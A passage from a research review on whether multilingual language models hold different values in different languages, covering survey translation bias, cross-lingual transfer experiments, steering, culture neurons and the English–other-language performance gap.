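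Translation also affects how people answer. Velez, Saavedra Cisneros and Gomez (2024), in *Language Barriers*, randomly assigned 3,026 bilingual Latinos to English or Spanish versions of political surveys. They found item bias, which means that people with the same underlying attitude answer a question differently depending on the version. It affected questions about identity, attitudes and even political knowledge. The political science site Good Authority attributes a sudden shift in Vietnamese attitudes in the World Values Survey to a change in the survey's translation.

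A model that answers differently in two languages may therefore be doing what bilingual people do, without having learned a separate set of values for each language.

### Early tests of multilingual models

In 2022, Arora and colleagues tested three models, mBERT, XLM and XLM-R, with survey statements machine-translated into 13 languages. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' answers differed significantly for 42% to 51% of the pairs of countries. But these differences were only weakly related, if at all, to how people in those countries had answered. Averaged over the 11 subjects into which the researchers grouped the questions, the correlation between the models' scores and the survey's was about 0.15 for mBERT, 0.06 for XLM and zero for XLM-R.

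None of the individual correlations was statistically significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 to be significant, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship on some subject. But averages this close to zero are hard to reconcile with the local-values explanation. The models' results also often differed from one another, even though mBERT and XLM were both trained on Wikipedia.

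A year later, *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer pattern in ChatGPT. The researchers asked it in 11 languages to list ten public holidays, songs, books, mountains and other things. In Chinese, its list of holidays included Thanksgiving, Halloween and St Patrick's Day. They gave a point for each item that belonged to a culture associated with the language of the question. ChatGPT averaged 7.3 out of 10 in English and 1.4 in the other languages. Baidu's ERNIE, trained on both Chinese and English, scored 7.6 in Chinese, compared with 1.8 for GPT-4, so not all models had this problem.

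Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions about values in six languages and placed its answers on a map based on the World Values Survey. Its answers in languages other than English were on average 0.39 away from those of people who speak the language, but only 0.10 away from those of English speakers. In English, Chinese and Arabic, ChatGPT strongly disagreed that homosexuality is never justifiable, although the typical survey answer was "Neutral" among Chinese speakers and "Agree" among Arabic speakers.

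The result was weaker on a second test, of political views, where the two distances were 0.25 and 0.20. On this test, ChatGPT's Indonesian and Hindi answers were closer to those of local people than to those of English-speaking people. The paper's statement that ChatGPT's answers were closer to English ones "in all cases" is true only if they are compared with ChatGPT's own answers in English.

### When the form of the question changes the answer

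The simplest way to score a model's moral judgements is to ask yes-or-no questions and count the yeses, but "yes" doesn't mean the same thing in every language. If someone asks "Do you not agree?", a Japanese speaker who disagrees can answer *hai* ("yes") to confirm that they don't agree. An English speaker who disagrees might say either "yes" or "no".

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) tested how much such conventions matter. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 sol, to questions about up to 105 short moral stories in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. When read by a fixed rule, the opening "yes" or "no" conflicted with the rest of the sentence in 3.3% of replies to plain questions such as "Was what Finn did wrong?" and in 31.3% of replies to negative ones such as "Wasn't what Finn did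 wrong?" A program that read only the first word could therefore have recorded a difference in values where the models had made the same judgement.

The researchers also asked each question with the opposite term. Let $q_{\text{wrong}}$ be the share of clear answers that call the act wrong when the question is "Was it wrong?", and $q_{\text{right}}$ the share that call it wrong when the question is "Was it right?" The average of the two estimates the model's judgement, and half the difference estimates its bias towards "yes":

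$$s=\frac{q_{\text{wrong}}+q_{\text{right}}}{2}\qquad b=\frac{q_{\text{wrong}}-q_{\text{right}}}{2}$$

If a model answers "yes, it was wrong" 60% of the time and "no, it wasn't right" 80% of the time, $s$ is 0.7 and $b$ is −0.1. A negative $b$ means that the model is biased toward answering "no". Every model had this bias in every language, with an average $b$ of −0.11, but its size depended on the combination of model and language. A researcher who asked only "Was it wrong?" could mistake a difference in this bias for a moral difference between, say, Korean and German.

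With these habits averaged out, language made less difference than the choice of model. When models chose between two explicit statements, the same model's judgements in two languages correlated at 0.88 on average, compared with 0.81 for two models' judgements in the same language. The average difference per story, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.10 between languages and 0.15 between models. All six languages have plenty of digital text, so the effect of language might be larger in languages with less, such as Swahili or Tamil.

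Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, reduced the translation problem by using survey questions translated by people into eight European languages. A "polyglot" model would have the same opinions in every language, while a "multitude" would answer like a group of people who each spoke a different language. The more than 30 models tested fell in between. On some questions, all the models gave the same answer in every language. Consistent, instruction-tuned models did answer differently in different languages, but only on certain questions.

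#### Arabic questions and Arabic instructions

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, separated the language of a survey question from that of the instructions around it. They tested JEV, a model that gives a probability for each answer option instead of writing text. It answered 24 questions from Hofstede's values survey as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched for age and gender. The researchers then measured how far its answers moved in the direction of the published difference between the two countries, where 100% is a movement of the same size:

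| | English questions | Arabic questions |
|---|---|---|
| English instructions | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic instructions | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Switching the questions to Arabic reduced the movement by about 29 points, while switching the instructions reduced it by about 4, which may be due to chance. If Arabic text had generally prompted JEV to answer more like a Saudi, the language of the instructions should have mattered too. The largest reductions came from particular statements. In a related test, the Saudi and American personas gave different answers in English on whether one should ever break an organisation's rules, but almost the same answer in Arabic.

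Asseri and Asseri used only the official Arabic translation, so they can't tell whether the effect comes from Arabic itself or from that translator's choices. When they also asked the questions without a persona, using Arabic did not make JEV's answers more Saudi. On a scale from 0 (its answers with American personas) to 1 (its answers with Saudi personas), it scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic.

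### When the model is less reliable

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 models with downloadable weights on moral dilemmas in six languages. One of their collections, UniMoral, has judgements that native speakers made separately in each language. A model that had learned local values should match Hindi speakers in Hindi about as well as it matches English speakers in English. The researchers scored the match with weighted F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1:

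| Language | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation can't explain these differences, because the collection exists natively in all six languages. The gap between English and Arabic or Hindi fits the reliability explanation, since the web has far less text in Arabic and Hindi. The Hindi score is so low that it probably reflects a failure at the task. On a test with two equally common answers, random guessing would score about 0.5, and giving the same answer every time would score about 0.33. Part of the gap could also come from the annotators. If the Hindi annotators disagreed with each other more than the English ones did, their majority view would be harder for any model to predict.

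CMoralEval, another of the collections, has judgements by Chinese annotators. Models matched these annotators slightly better in Russian, at 0.51, than in English, Chinese or Spanish. If a question in Chinese brought out Chinese values, the match should have been best in Chinese.

Models also give worse advice in some languages. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 questions about subjects such as health, business and education. They based the questions on what people ask chatbots and left out any reference to a culture. Five models answered each question ten times in each of six languages, and another model, Cohere's Command A, graded the answers out of five. All five models scored highest in English, and their answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently scored lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

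To check whether the grader just preferred English text, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, which suggests that the Hindi advice was worse, at least by this grader's standards. Comparing the values in English and Hindi advice would therefore also mean comparing better answers with worse ones.

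### Whether the answers become more local

Jain and Chopra's results also give some support to the local-values explanation. They translated all the answers into English and had a model assign each one to Western, Indian, Chinese, African, Latin American or Jewish culture. The model matched most answers to the culture associated with their original language, though the questions mentioned no culture. By contrast, ChatGPT offered Thanksgiving to Chinese speakers in 2023.

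However, these labels describe an answer's cultural context rather than the values in its advice. The grading model also had to choose one of six cultures, so it could not label an answer as neutral. In a further test, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on factual questions about different countries changed with the language of the question, while adding random strings had no comparable effect. This is evidence of which facts the model can recall in each language, not of its values.

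The better evidence for local values comes from the study of debate statements, in which Qwen's answers in Chinese closely matched Chinese values. Farid and colleagues found much less evidence of them in the reasons a later model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave for its moral judgements. A second model labelled the ethical theory behind each explanation. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, was the most common theory in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, was the most common in Hindi.

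Farid and colleagues consider the Hindi result broadly consistent with research on the importance of duty in South Asia. But their 13 models agreed with native speakers less in Hindi than in any other language tested, so an emphasis on duty did not bring the models' conclusions much closer to Indian ones. An expert checked the labels on only 40 explanations, all in English or Hindi, so the labels for the other four languages are less certain.

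#### Tracing answers to training text

Farid and colleagues also looked for the sources of a model's moral reasoning. They used OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the public training data of the model OLMo 2 for phrases that also occur in the model's answers. About 3.1% of the tokens in its English answers were in passages copied word for word, and the figures for other languages were similarly low. They conclude that the model draws general patterns from its training text instead of reproducing it.

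Low overlap is good evidence against copying, but weak evidence about where the model's values came from. A model could repeat a common opinion in new words, and OLMoTrace would find no match. The researchers also found that most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, including about 89% for Chinese. This is almost inevitable, because a search for exact Chinese phrases will mostly find Chinese text. Farid and colleagues acknowledge that a match does not prove that a document caused a judgement.

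#### Chinese values in six languages

*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models support Chinese values more when prompted in Chinese. Its collection, C-Voices, has 14,400 dilemmas in each of six languages. They cover the 12 "core socialist values" that the Chinese Communist Party promotes, including harmony, patriotism, the rule of law and integrity. DeepSeek's model wrote the dilemmas on topics from the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, and reviewers removed a quarter of them. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a value and another that sacrifices it, often for personal gain.

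Four models rated how much the first action resembled what they would do. The researchers give average scores for four of the languages:

| Model | Chinese | English | Japanese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 89.0 | 93.7 | 90.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.0 | 89.0 | 91.8 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 87.5 | 88.5 | 87.0 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.6 | 88.1 | 79.6 | 91.4 |

No model scored highest in Chinese, and Mistral's score there was by far its lowest, which is the opposite of what the local-values explanation predicts. But the test may not be specific enough to Chinese culture to rule that explanation out. People in most countries would prefer integrity to personal gain, so a high score may only mean that a model recognises good behaviour. Mistral's low score in Chinese could then be another sign of poor reliability.

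The choice of measure also matters. Qwen3-8B's ratings ranged over 4.7 points between languages, but when it had to choose between the two actions, it chose the one that upheld the value between 61.7% and 62.7% of the time in all four. (The caption of the table with these figures calls them ratings, but the paper's text treats them as choices.)

Xu and colleagues then tried to change the models' answers by steering, which means altering a model's internal representations while it runs. At each layer, they averaged the representations of actions that upheld a value and of actions that sacrificed it, then computed a vector for the direction between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this vector at selected layers raised the ratings by an average of 5.9 points across the models and languages in the table. Mistral gained almost 20 points in Chinese. Vectors computed from Chinese text also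 raised ratings in the other five languages, so the models must represent some of the contrast between the two kinds of action in the same way in all six. The shared part may be as general as the difference between responsible and selfish behaviour.

### Whether models impose English norms

In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave four models a questionnaire about six moral concerns (care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity) in eight languages, 100 times per language. The scores differed significantly between languages, and Aksoy concluded that models do not simply impose English norms on other languages. This conclusion seems to contradict Wang and colleagues.

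Aksoy tested whether a model's answers differ between languages, while Wang and colleagues measured how close its answers are to those of each language's speakers. Suppose English speakers rate the importance of authority at 2 on a ten-point scale and Arabic speakers rate it at 8, while a model answers 2 in English and 3 in Arabic. If the model answers consistently, 100 repetitions will make the difference highly significant, and Aksoy's test will count against English dominance. Wang and colleagues would find the Arabic answer one point from English speakers and five from Arabic speakers, and conclude that English dominates.

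Aksoy's more detailed results are compatible with English dominance. Most of the differences between English and each other language were not significant. The main exception was Spanish, where the scores for proportionality, loyalty and authority differed more. Aksoy also compared the models with 100 people for each of six languages. The models were closest to people in English and further from them in Arabic and Japanese, much as Farid and colleagues found.

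Some of the differences between languages may reflect how models use the rating scale rather than what they value. Aksoy divided the languages into a Western group (English, French, Spanish and Russian) and a non-Western one (Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese). Two of the four models, MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1, gave all six moral concerns lower average ratings in the non-Western group. MistralNeMo's rating for care, for example, fell from 3.97 to 3.13 on a five-point scale. These models probably did not learn from Arabic and Japanese text that every kind of moral concern matters less. A simpler explanation is that they use the scale differently in different languages, as Harzing found people do.

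Differences between models account for a smaller part of the conflict. GPT-4o-mini rated authority higher in the non-Western languages, while Aksoy's other three models rated it lower. In C-Voices, Mistral's scores varied by 28 points between languages and Qwen2.5-32B's by less than 5. A researcher who tested only Mistral would therefore report a much larger effect of language on a model's values than one who tested only Qwen. Even for a single model, researchers can reach different conclusions about English dominance depending on whether they compare its answers with each other or with people's answers.

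## How values pass from one language to another inside a model

Training a multilingual model on text in one language can change its answers in another. This is called cross-lingual transfer, and it happens because the model's languages share parameters. For example, after a developer trains a model on a few thousand Korean sentences, its answer to a German question about whether interesting work is important may change, even though none of the new text was in German.

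A simplified example shows what determines the size of this effect. Let the model score the answer "important" by multiplying a list of parameters $w$ by its representation $x$ of the question. A training step that favours this answer in Korean adds a small multiple $\eta$ of the Korean representation to $w$, so the German score changes by:

$$\Delta\text{score}_{\text{German}}=\eta\,(x_{\text{Korean}}\cdot x_{\text{German}})$$

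If both representations have length 1, the Korean score rises by $\eta$ and the German score by $\eta$ times the cosine of the angle between them. The German score rises nearly as much as the Korean one if the cosine is 0.9, but hardly at all if it is 0.1. Real models have many layers, and training also changes the representations, as Mukherjee and colleagues found when they added a second language to small English models.

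### One store of values or several

A model might have one set of values that it uses in every language, a separate set for each language, or a mix, with some values shared by all its languages and others specific to one. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) sets out what the first two possibilities predict for political opinions.

| | One shared store | Separate stores | Mixture |
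|---|---|---|---|
| Answers before further training | Nearly the same in every language | Different, or the same by coincidence | The same on some questions only |
| Answers after training in English | Change equally in every language | Change only in English | Change in other languages too, but by less or only on some questions |
| Internal representations | The same for all languages | Different for each language | Partly the same |

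A model could give identical answers in several languages because they share a store of values, or because separate stores agree after the developer used similar post-training data in each language. Comparing answers therefore isn't enough to choose between these possibilities. Training the model in one language and testing it in others is more informative. Almost any result between full transfer and no transfer fits a mixture of shared and separate values, so calling a model a mixture isn't very useful unless we know which values its languages share.

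### Training on scripture, Wikipedia and news

In *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024) ran an early test of this kind on mT5, a multilingual model trained to fill in missing text. They mostly studied its smallest version, which has 300 million parameters. They used 237 of Arora and colleagues' fill-in sentences from the World Values Survey to record which of two answers the model preferred in each of 13 languages. They then trained it further in Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian and repeated the test.

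The training text came from Wikipedia, the Bible or the Quran, and each source had the same sentences in all four languages. The researchers also tried English news articles from the *New Yorker*, Reuters and Fox News. After training on 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia or the news, between 7% and 35% of the answers changed, depending on the text and the test language. After the same amount of the Bible or the Quran, between 9% and 43% changed.

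In any one test language, training mT5 on Farsi, Korean, Hindi or Russian text changed its answers to much the same questions. On average, only 14% of the changes occurred with just one of the four training languages. But the affected questions differed between test languages, such as German and Greek. Choenni and colleagues therefore speculate that mT5 stores values separately for each language, since a shared store should have produced more similar changes across the test languages.

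Counting changed answers is a weak test of this idea. Suppose that, on a logarithmic scale, the model scores "important" above "unimportant" by 0.1 in German and by 2.0 in Greek. Training that lowers both gaps by 0.5 reverses the German answer but not the Greek one, although it had the same effect in both languages. The researchers' comparison of the full answer probabilities is better evidence, because the same training moved those probabilities in different directions in different test languages.

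#### Whether the content of the text caused the changes

Choenni and colleagues tested whether a sentence and its translations change a model's answers in the same way. For example, a Bible verse about honouring one's parents might change the model's answer about obedience whether the model was trained on it in Korean or in Russian. They used TRAK, a method that estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular prediction, to find the 100 most influential sentences for every changed answer. When training in two languages had produced the same change, fewer than 5% of the influential sentences were translations of each other.

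This overlap may be no greater than chance. Two random sets of 100 sentences drawn from 2,000 would share about 5%, and from 10,000 (the size of the researchers' larger training sets) about 1%. By contrast, within one training language, the model often relied on the same sentences whichever language it answered in. The share of influential sentences that recurred across test languages was up to 20% for training in Farsi and Hindi, 49% for Korean and 62% for Russian. Something about particular Russian sentences, such as their vocabulary or length, seems to have mattered more than their meaning.

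Other results also count against an explanation based on cultural content. Training on Reuters articles, which the researchers had chosen as politically neutral, tended to change more answers than training on articles from the *New Yorker* or Fox News. After training on the Bible, the model's answers in Tagalog correlated better with survey answers from Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, which the researchers had picked for their different values. That looks more like a general improvement than the adoption of any one culture's views. But in three of these countries' own languages, the correlation with the home country fell, by 0.11 in Urdu, 0.08 in Serbian and 0.14 in Vietnamese. In German it rose by 0.11.

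Content probably had some effect, because the Bible and the Quran differed most in their influence on questions about religion. But the experiment had no control in which the model trained on text without cultural content, such as shuffled sentences, so we don't know how many answers any further training would have changed. mT5's original answers also matched people's views poorly in every language. Many of the changes may have been switches between answers the model rated almost equally, which are a poor basis for conclusions about how a model stores firm values.

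### Teaching opinions in English

Whereas the texts in Choenni and colleagues' experiment dealt with values only in passing, Weeber and colleagues trained models directly on opinions. They first gave 15 models 239 political statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from European websites that help voters choose a party. Six models answered consistently enough to analyse. Their overall political position did not differ significantly between English and the other four languages, although answers in German, Spanish and Italian favoured environmental protection more than answers in English did.

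The researchers then used direct preference optimisation on English party manifestos to train two of the models to prefer either left-wing or right-wing positions. The models' opinions moved by almost the same amount in all five languages. This fits a shared store, because with separate stores the German or Italian answers would have barely changed. However, the result might not extend to Arabic or Hindi, because the five languages are closely related in vocabulary and script and their speakers live in similar political systems.

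*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports a similar effect in a wider range of languages. Training a model on Dolly, a set of general instructions in English, lowered its scores on a test of compassion in most other languages. The score fell from 61.9% to 18.7% in Portuguese and from 60.0% to 17.8% in Vietnamese. These figures are very rough because each language had between three and ten questions. Training on English code did not cause similar drops, which suggests that the subject of the English text mattered as well as its language.

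How well training transfers between languages may depend little on cultural similarity. *MET* (2026) trained models in moral reasoning in one language and tested them in others. Korean and Hindi both put the verb at the end of a sentence, and training in either one raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Although China and Korea share a Confucian heritage, training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Differences this small could be noise, but they fit the simplified example above, in which transfer depends on how similarly the model represents two languages.

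Weeber and colleagues' findings are compatible with those for mT5. Preference training rewards a model for taking one side of a political question, so it changes whatever the languages share on that question. Training on a few thousand Bible verses does not move the model in a consistent direction, and each language's answers drift depending on how confident the model was in them. The two experiments also used very different models, so neither result refutes the other.

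### English-like states inside models

If a model shares much of its processing between languages and is trained mostly on English text, the shared part might resemble English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, looked for signs of this using the logit lens. A model's last step converts its final representation into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies that step to representations from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the model's prediction at that point.

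For sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, the intermediate representations of words that carry much of the meaning were close to English words. They matched the target language only in later layers. Steering the models also worked better with vectors computed from English text than with vectors computed from text in the language of the conversation. The steering result is stronger evidence because it shows that the English-like representations affect what the model writes.

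An English-like representation doesn't necessarily carry English speakers' values. While producing a Chinese answer, a model may form a representation close to the English word "duty" but still connect it with parents and ancestors in a way that English text seldom does. The logit lens can also match representations only to words in the model's vocabulary, so if that vocabulary is mostly English, the nearest word may be English even when the representation isn't specific to any language.

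Larger models may depend less on English. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) finds that larger models tend to move their representations into a separate region for each language. As they did so, their accuracy fell and they gained less from what they had learned in other languages. Separation therefore hurts performance on questions that have the same answer everywhere.

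#### Changing the share of English

English dominates the training data of nearly all existing models, so studying them can't show whether that dominance causes the shared representations. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues therefore trained five models of their own for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026). Four models, with about 178 million parameters each, learned from text that was between 20% and 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. The fifth learned from only those four languages.

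To see what the models had in common, the researchers trained transcoders, which are additional networks that imitate a model's internal calculations using a large number of features. Only a few features are active at a time, so researchers can often tell what each one responds to. For a feature $f$, let $p_l(f)$ be the share of its active passages that are in language $l$. Its multilingual score is the entropy of these shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

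$$H(f)=-\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5}p_l(f)\log p_l(f)$$

A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, one that responds equally to English and German scores about 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five languages scores 1.

The scores were low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again near the end, whatever the share of English, even in the model trained without any. English dominance alone therefore does not explain shared representations. They seem to arise whenever a sufficiently deep model learns several languages, although smaller models with only four layers did not show the pattern.

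The mixture still affected how close the shared representations were to English. As English's share of the data grew, the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84%. Reducing the share of English might therefore make the shared representations less close to English while keeping the benefits of sharing. Harrasse and colleagues did not test whether this would change a model's values, because they studied how models represent and predict simple text. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

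They also found unexpected signs of transfer. Further training on German altered features that respond to Arabic, which has a different script and an unrelated grammar. Most of the large changes were in the late layers, where the model converts shared representations into words of a particular language.

The researchers could often push a model towards another language by switching a few late features off and others on. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes a case where this failed. After changes to a few selected features, only 0% to 5% of a model's outputs were in English, compared with 76% to 97% after broader interventions on its internal state. So the choice of output language may involve many features at once, at least when a model defaults to English.

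### Neurons that respond to one culture

Researchers have also looked for parts of a model that respond to a culture, not just its language. A neuron is a number that a layer computes for each token, and it counts as active when it is above zero. In *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Namazifard and Galke (2025) collected text associated with six languages: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The text included proverbs, survey answers, poems and questions about etiquette. In four models, they picked out the 1% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated in a few cultures, using an entropy score much like the one above.

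They then found language neurons in the same way, from ordinary Wikipedia text, and removed them from the list of culture neurons. On average, 56.7% remained, most of them in the upper layers. When the researchers switched off one culture's neurons, the model became worse at predicting text from that culture but hardly worse at predicting text from the other five cultures.

These results suggest separate storage, but the method is biased toward that conclusion. Namazifard and Galke report that no neuron belonged to all six cultures. A neuron equally active for all six would have had the highest possible entropy, so it could not have been among the 1% with the lowest. The culture sets were also largely in different languages and drew on different kinds of text. A neuron that responds to Persian poetry, for example, might count as a Persian culture neuron because Wikipedia contains few poems.

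Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, object to measuring activity at all. Most words in a text about a Danish wedding have nothing to do with Denmark, so a neuron's average activity is a poor sign of its role. They instead estimated how much each neuron contributes to a correct answer about a country's everyday life:

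$$s=n\,\frac{\partial P(\text{correct answer})}{\partial n}$$

Here $n$ is the neuron's activity, and $s$ approximates how far the probability of the correct answer would fall if the researchers set the neuron to zero. They subtracted each neuron's scores on control tasks that needed no cultural knowledge, to avoid counting neurons that only help with answering multiple-choice questions or recognising country names.

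This method found neurons that help the model answer questions about many cultures. They made up less than 1% of all neurons and were mostly in the early and middle layers. Switching them off lowered scores on cultural tests by up to 30%, with little effect on most other language tasks. Yamamoto and colleagues also found neurons tied to particular countries, but switching those off affected answers about related cultures too.

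The second study is better evidence about how models answer questions, because it selected neurons by their effect on answers. It supports the idea that a model uses some of the same components for every culture but keeps part of its knowledge about each one separate. Neither study shows where a model's own values are, because Namazifard and Galke measured text prediction, and Yamamoto and colleagues had models predict how people in a given country would answer a survey.

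### Local knowledge that models do not express

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) uses the colour of pumpkins to show that a model can know a local fact and still give the American answer in the local language. Most pumpkins in Japan are green, and Japanese speakers who are learning English often say that pumpkins are green. When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it said orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly said green.

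Researchers tested models with questions that offered one American answer and one local one, such as two first names or two cities. Models chose the local answer much more often when asked in English with a sentence like "I live in Turkey" than when asked in Turkish without it. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for one model in Bengali. It was smaller in larger models, at 22 points for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 35 for the 9-billion one. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, reduced the gap sharply.

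The researchers then computed steering vectors from the difference between the model's internal states with and without a sentence naming the country. They also averaged the vectors from other cultures and applied the result to a culture that was not in the average:

| Answers that fit the culture (%) | Language alone | Vector from other cultures | Vector from the same culture | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
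| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

Guessing would score 50%, so the language of the question was only a weak cue. The second column is more surprising, because a vector built without Turkish examples made the answers more Turkish. The vector also helped when the options came from several cultures, which suggests it did more than push the model away from American answers. The model seems to have a general way of adapting to a place that works across languages. Similarly, the vectors that Xu and colleagues computed from Chinese moral dilemmas also worked in five other languages.

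Vectors for a language have much less effect than vectors for a place. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) describes a system that steered models towards a region's language to improve their answers about its culture. Accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points and sometimes fell. Veselovsky and colleagues also had less success with vectors based on the difference between a question and its translation. This is some evidence that models separate language from culture internally, even though their training data mix the two.

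Naming a country made the stories that models wrote more alike and more stereotypical, while steering largely avoided both problems. However, other models judged the stories, not readers in the countries concerned.

#### The default country

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, tested which countries' norms models follow when the prompt doesn't name a country. They wrote 9,261 situations based on documented norms in 75 countries. In Indonesia, for instance, a host usually puts a wrapped present aside to open later. With no country in the prompt, three models gave advice that fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70. Naming the country narrowed the gap to 7–9 points.

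The models' internal states showed the same default. In all three models, adding a country's name to the prompt changed the state least when the country was the United States. Countries with similar answers in the World Values Survey also tended to have similar representations, with correlations of 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52. The models had therefore learned something about how values differ between countries.

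The researchers also showed how easily other text in the prompt can override such knowledge. When they told the models something false, such as that Indonesians open presents at once, Llama 3.1 gave the right advice in only 25.5% of the cases it had handled correctly when given just the country's name. The figure rose to 88.9% when they prevented the model from using the false statement in its calculations, which shows that the model still had the knowledge and the statement had only kept it from affecting the answer.

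All of these prompts were in English, so Arif and colleagues can't say whether Indonesian prompts would have produced a different default. Other studies disagree about where models lose local knowledge. Yu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *CulTrace*, found that models first identify a question's subject, then its culture and finally the answer, and that they identify less-represented cultures later and with more confusion. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), which tested 18 models on mythology, places the failure at the output stage instead. Both problems could occur in the same model. More training text would probably help a model that has trouble identifying the culture, but a model that fails at the output stage already has the knowledge it needs.

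### Shared facts and local answers

*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) uses two questions to explain why making a model more consistent across languages can make it less useful. The first is roughly what percentage of the human body is water. The answer should be the same in Korean and Greek, so a model that has learned it in English ought to give it in both. The second is what number to call in an emergency. A model that answers 911 in every language gives many people the wrong number.

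The researchers tested four ways of bringing a model's languages closer together, using Gemma 3 12B and questions in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The first method trained the model on the same instructions in every language. The second did this too, but also pushed the middle-layer representations of a sentence and its translation towards each other. The third trained the model to prefer answers in the language of the question, and the fourth steered it towards English without training it. The researchers measured shared facts with Global MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, and local facts with BLEnD questions from which they had removed the country's name.

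All four methods raised the average score on shared facts and lowered it on local ones. Pushing representations together raised the shared-fact score the most, by 2.3 points. Training the model to answer in the right language raised it by 1.9 points but lowered the local score by 3.4, the largest drop. Training on translated instructions raised the shared-fact score by 0.9 points, and steering towards English raised it by 0.3.

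The translated instructions may have caused some of the loss of local knowledge. The researchers translated 6,000 English examples with Google Translate, so the model learned to discuss English speakers' concerns in Greek and Korean. But the translations can't explain the whole loss, because methods that also explicitly encouraged consistency used the same instructions and caused more of it, and steering the model towards English caused some without any training data.

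Han and colleagues found that they could recover some local answers by steering the model towards a place. Steering for shared facts worked best at layer 20 of 48, and steering for local answers at layer 28. Doing both at once, each at its own layer, improved both scores. This is further evidence for a mixture, since there would be little reason to expect the two kinds of knowledge to respond at different layers if the model kept them in a single shared store.

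The recovery was incomplete, and the models that had gained most from sharing were the hardest to restore. The experiment shows that one kind of steering couldn't bring back some cultural detail, which is weaker than Han and colleagues' conclusion that the detail is lost for good. Naming the country in the prompt would be a simple further test, because a model that still answered wrongly would be more likely to have lost the fact.

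The experiment also concerns facts, which have right and wrong local answers, whereas a question such as whether adult children should house their parents has no official answer to check against. If a model gives the same reply to such a question in every language, the effect might be to impose one culture's view, or it might be to avoid a guess about who is asking. Even facts can differ between countries that share a language. The emergency number is 112 in Madrid and 911 in Mexico City, but the researchers counted only Spain's answers as correct for Spanish.

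## Whether training on more languages narrows the performance gap

The performance gap is the difference in how well a model solves problems or follows instructions in different languages, regardless of the values its answers express. Because a model's languages share parameters, what it learns from English text can help it answer in Swahili, and training on Swahili text should help more directly. The gap may still not narrow, since the model's English may improve at the same time.

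### Measuring the gap

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) defines the gap as the loss in answer quality when a model receives the same content and question in another language instead of English. On a test with right answers, the gap for a language $l$ is:

$$\text{gap}_l=\text{score}_{\text{English}}-\text{score}_l$$

Suppose a developer's new model scores 90% in English, up from 80%, and 70% in Swahili, up from 60%. Both scores have risen by ten points, so the gap is still 20 points. Measured by errors, the change looks worse for Swahili speakers, who used to get twice as many wrong answers as English speakers (40% against 20%) and now get three times as many (30% against 10%).

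*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated phone's email, calendar and other apps, in English and ten other languages. Across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, the success rate in English rose from about 18% for the lowest-scoring size to 32% for the highest-scoring, while the average in the other languages rose from about 10% to 19%. The gap therefore widened from 8.1 to 12.7 percentage points. The researchers conclude that larger models do not close the gap. This is right in percentage points but less clear in relative terms, because the average in the other languages rose from about 55% to 60% of the English score.

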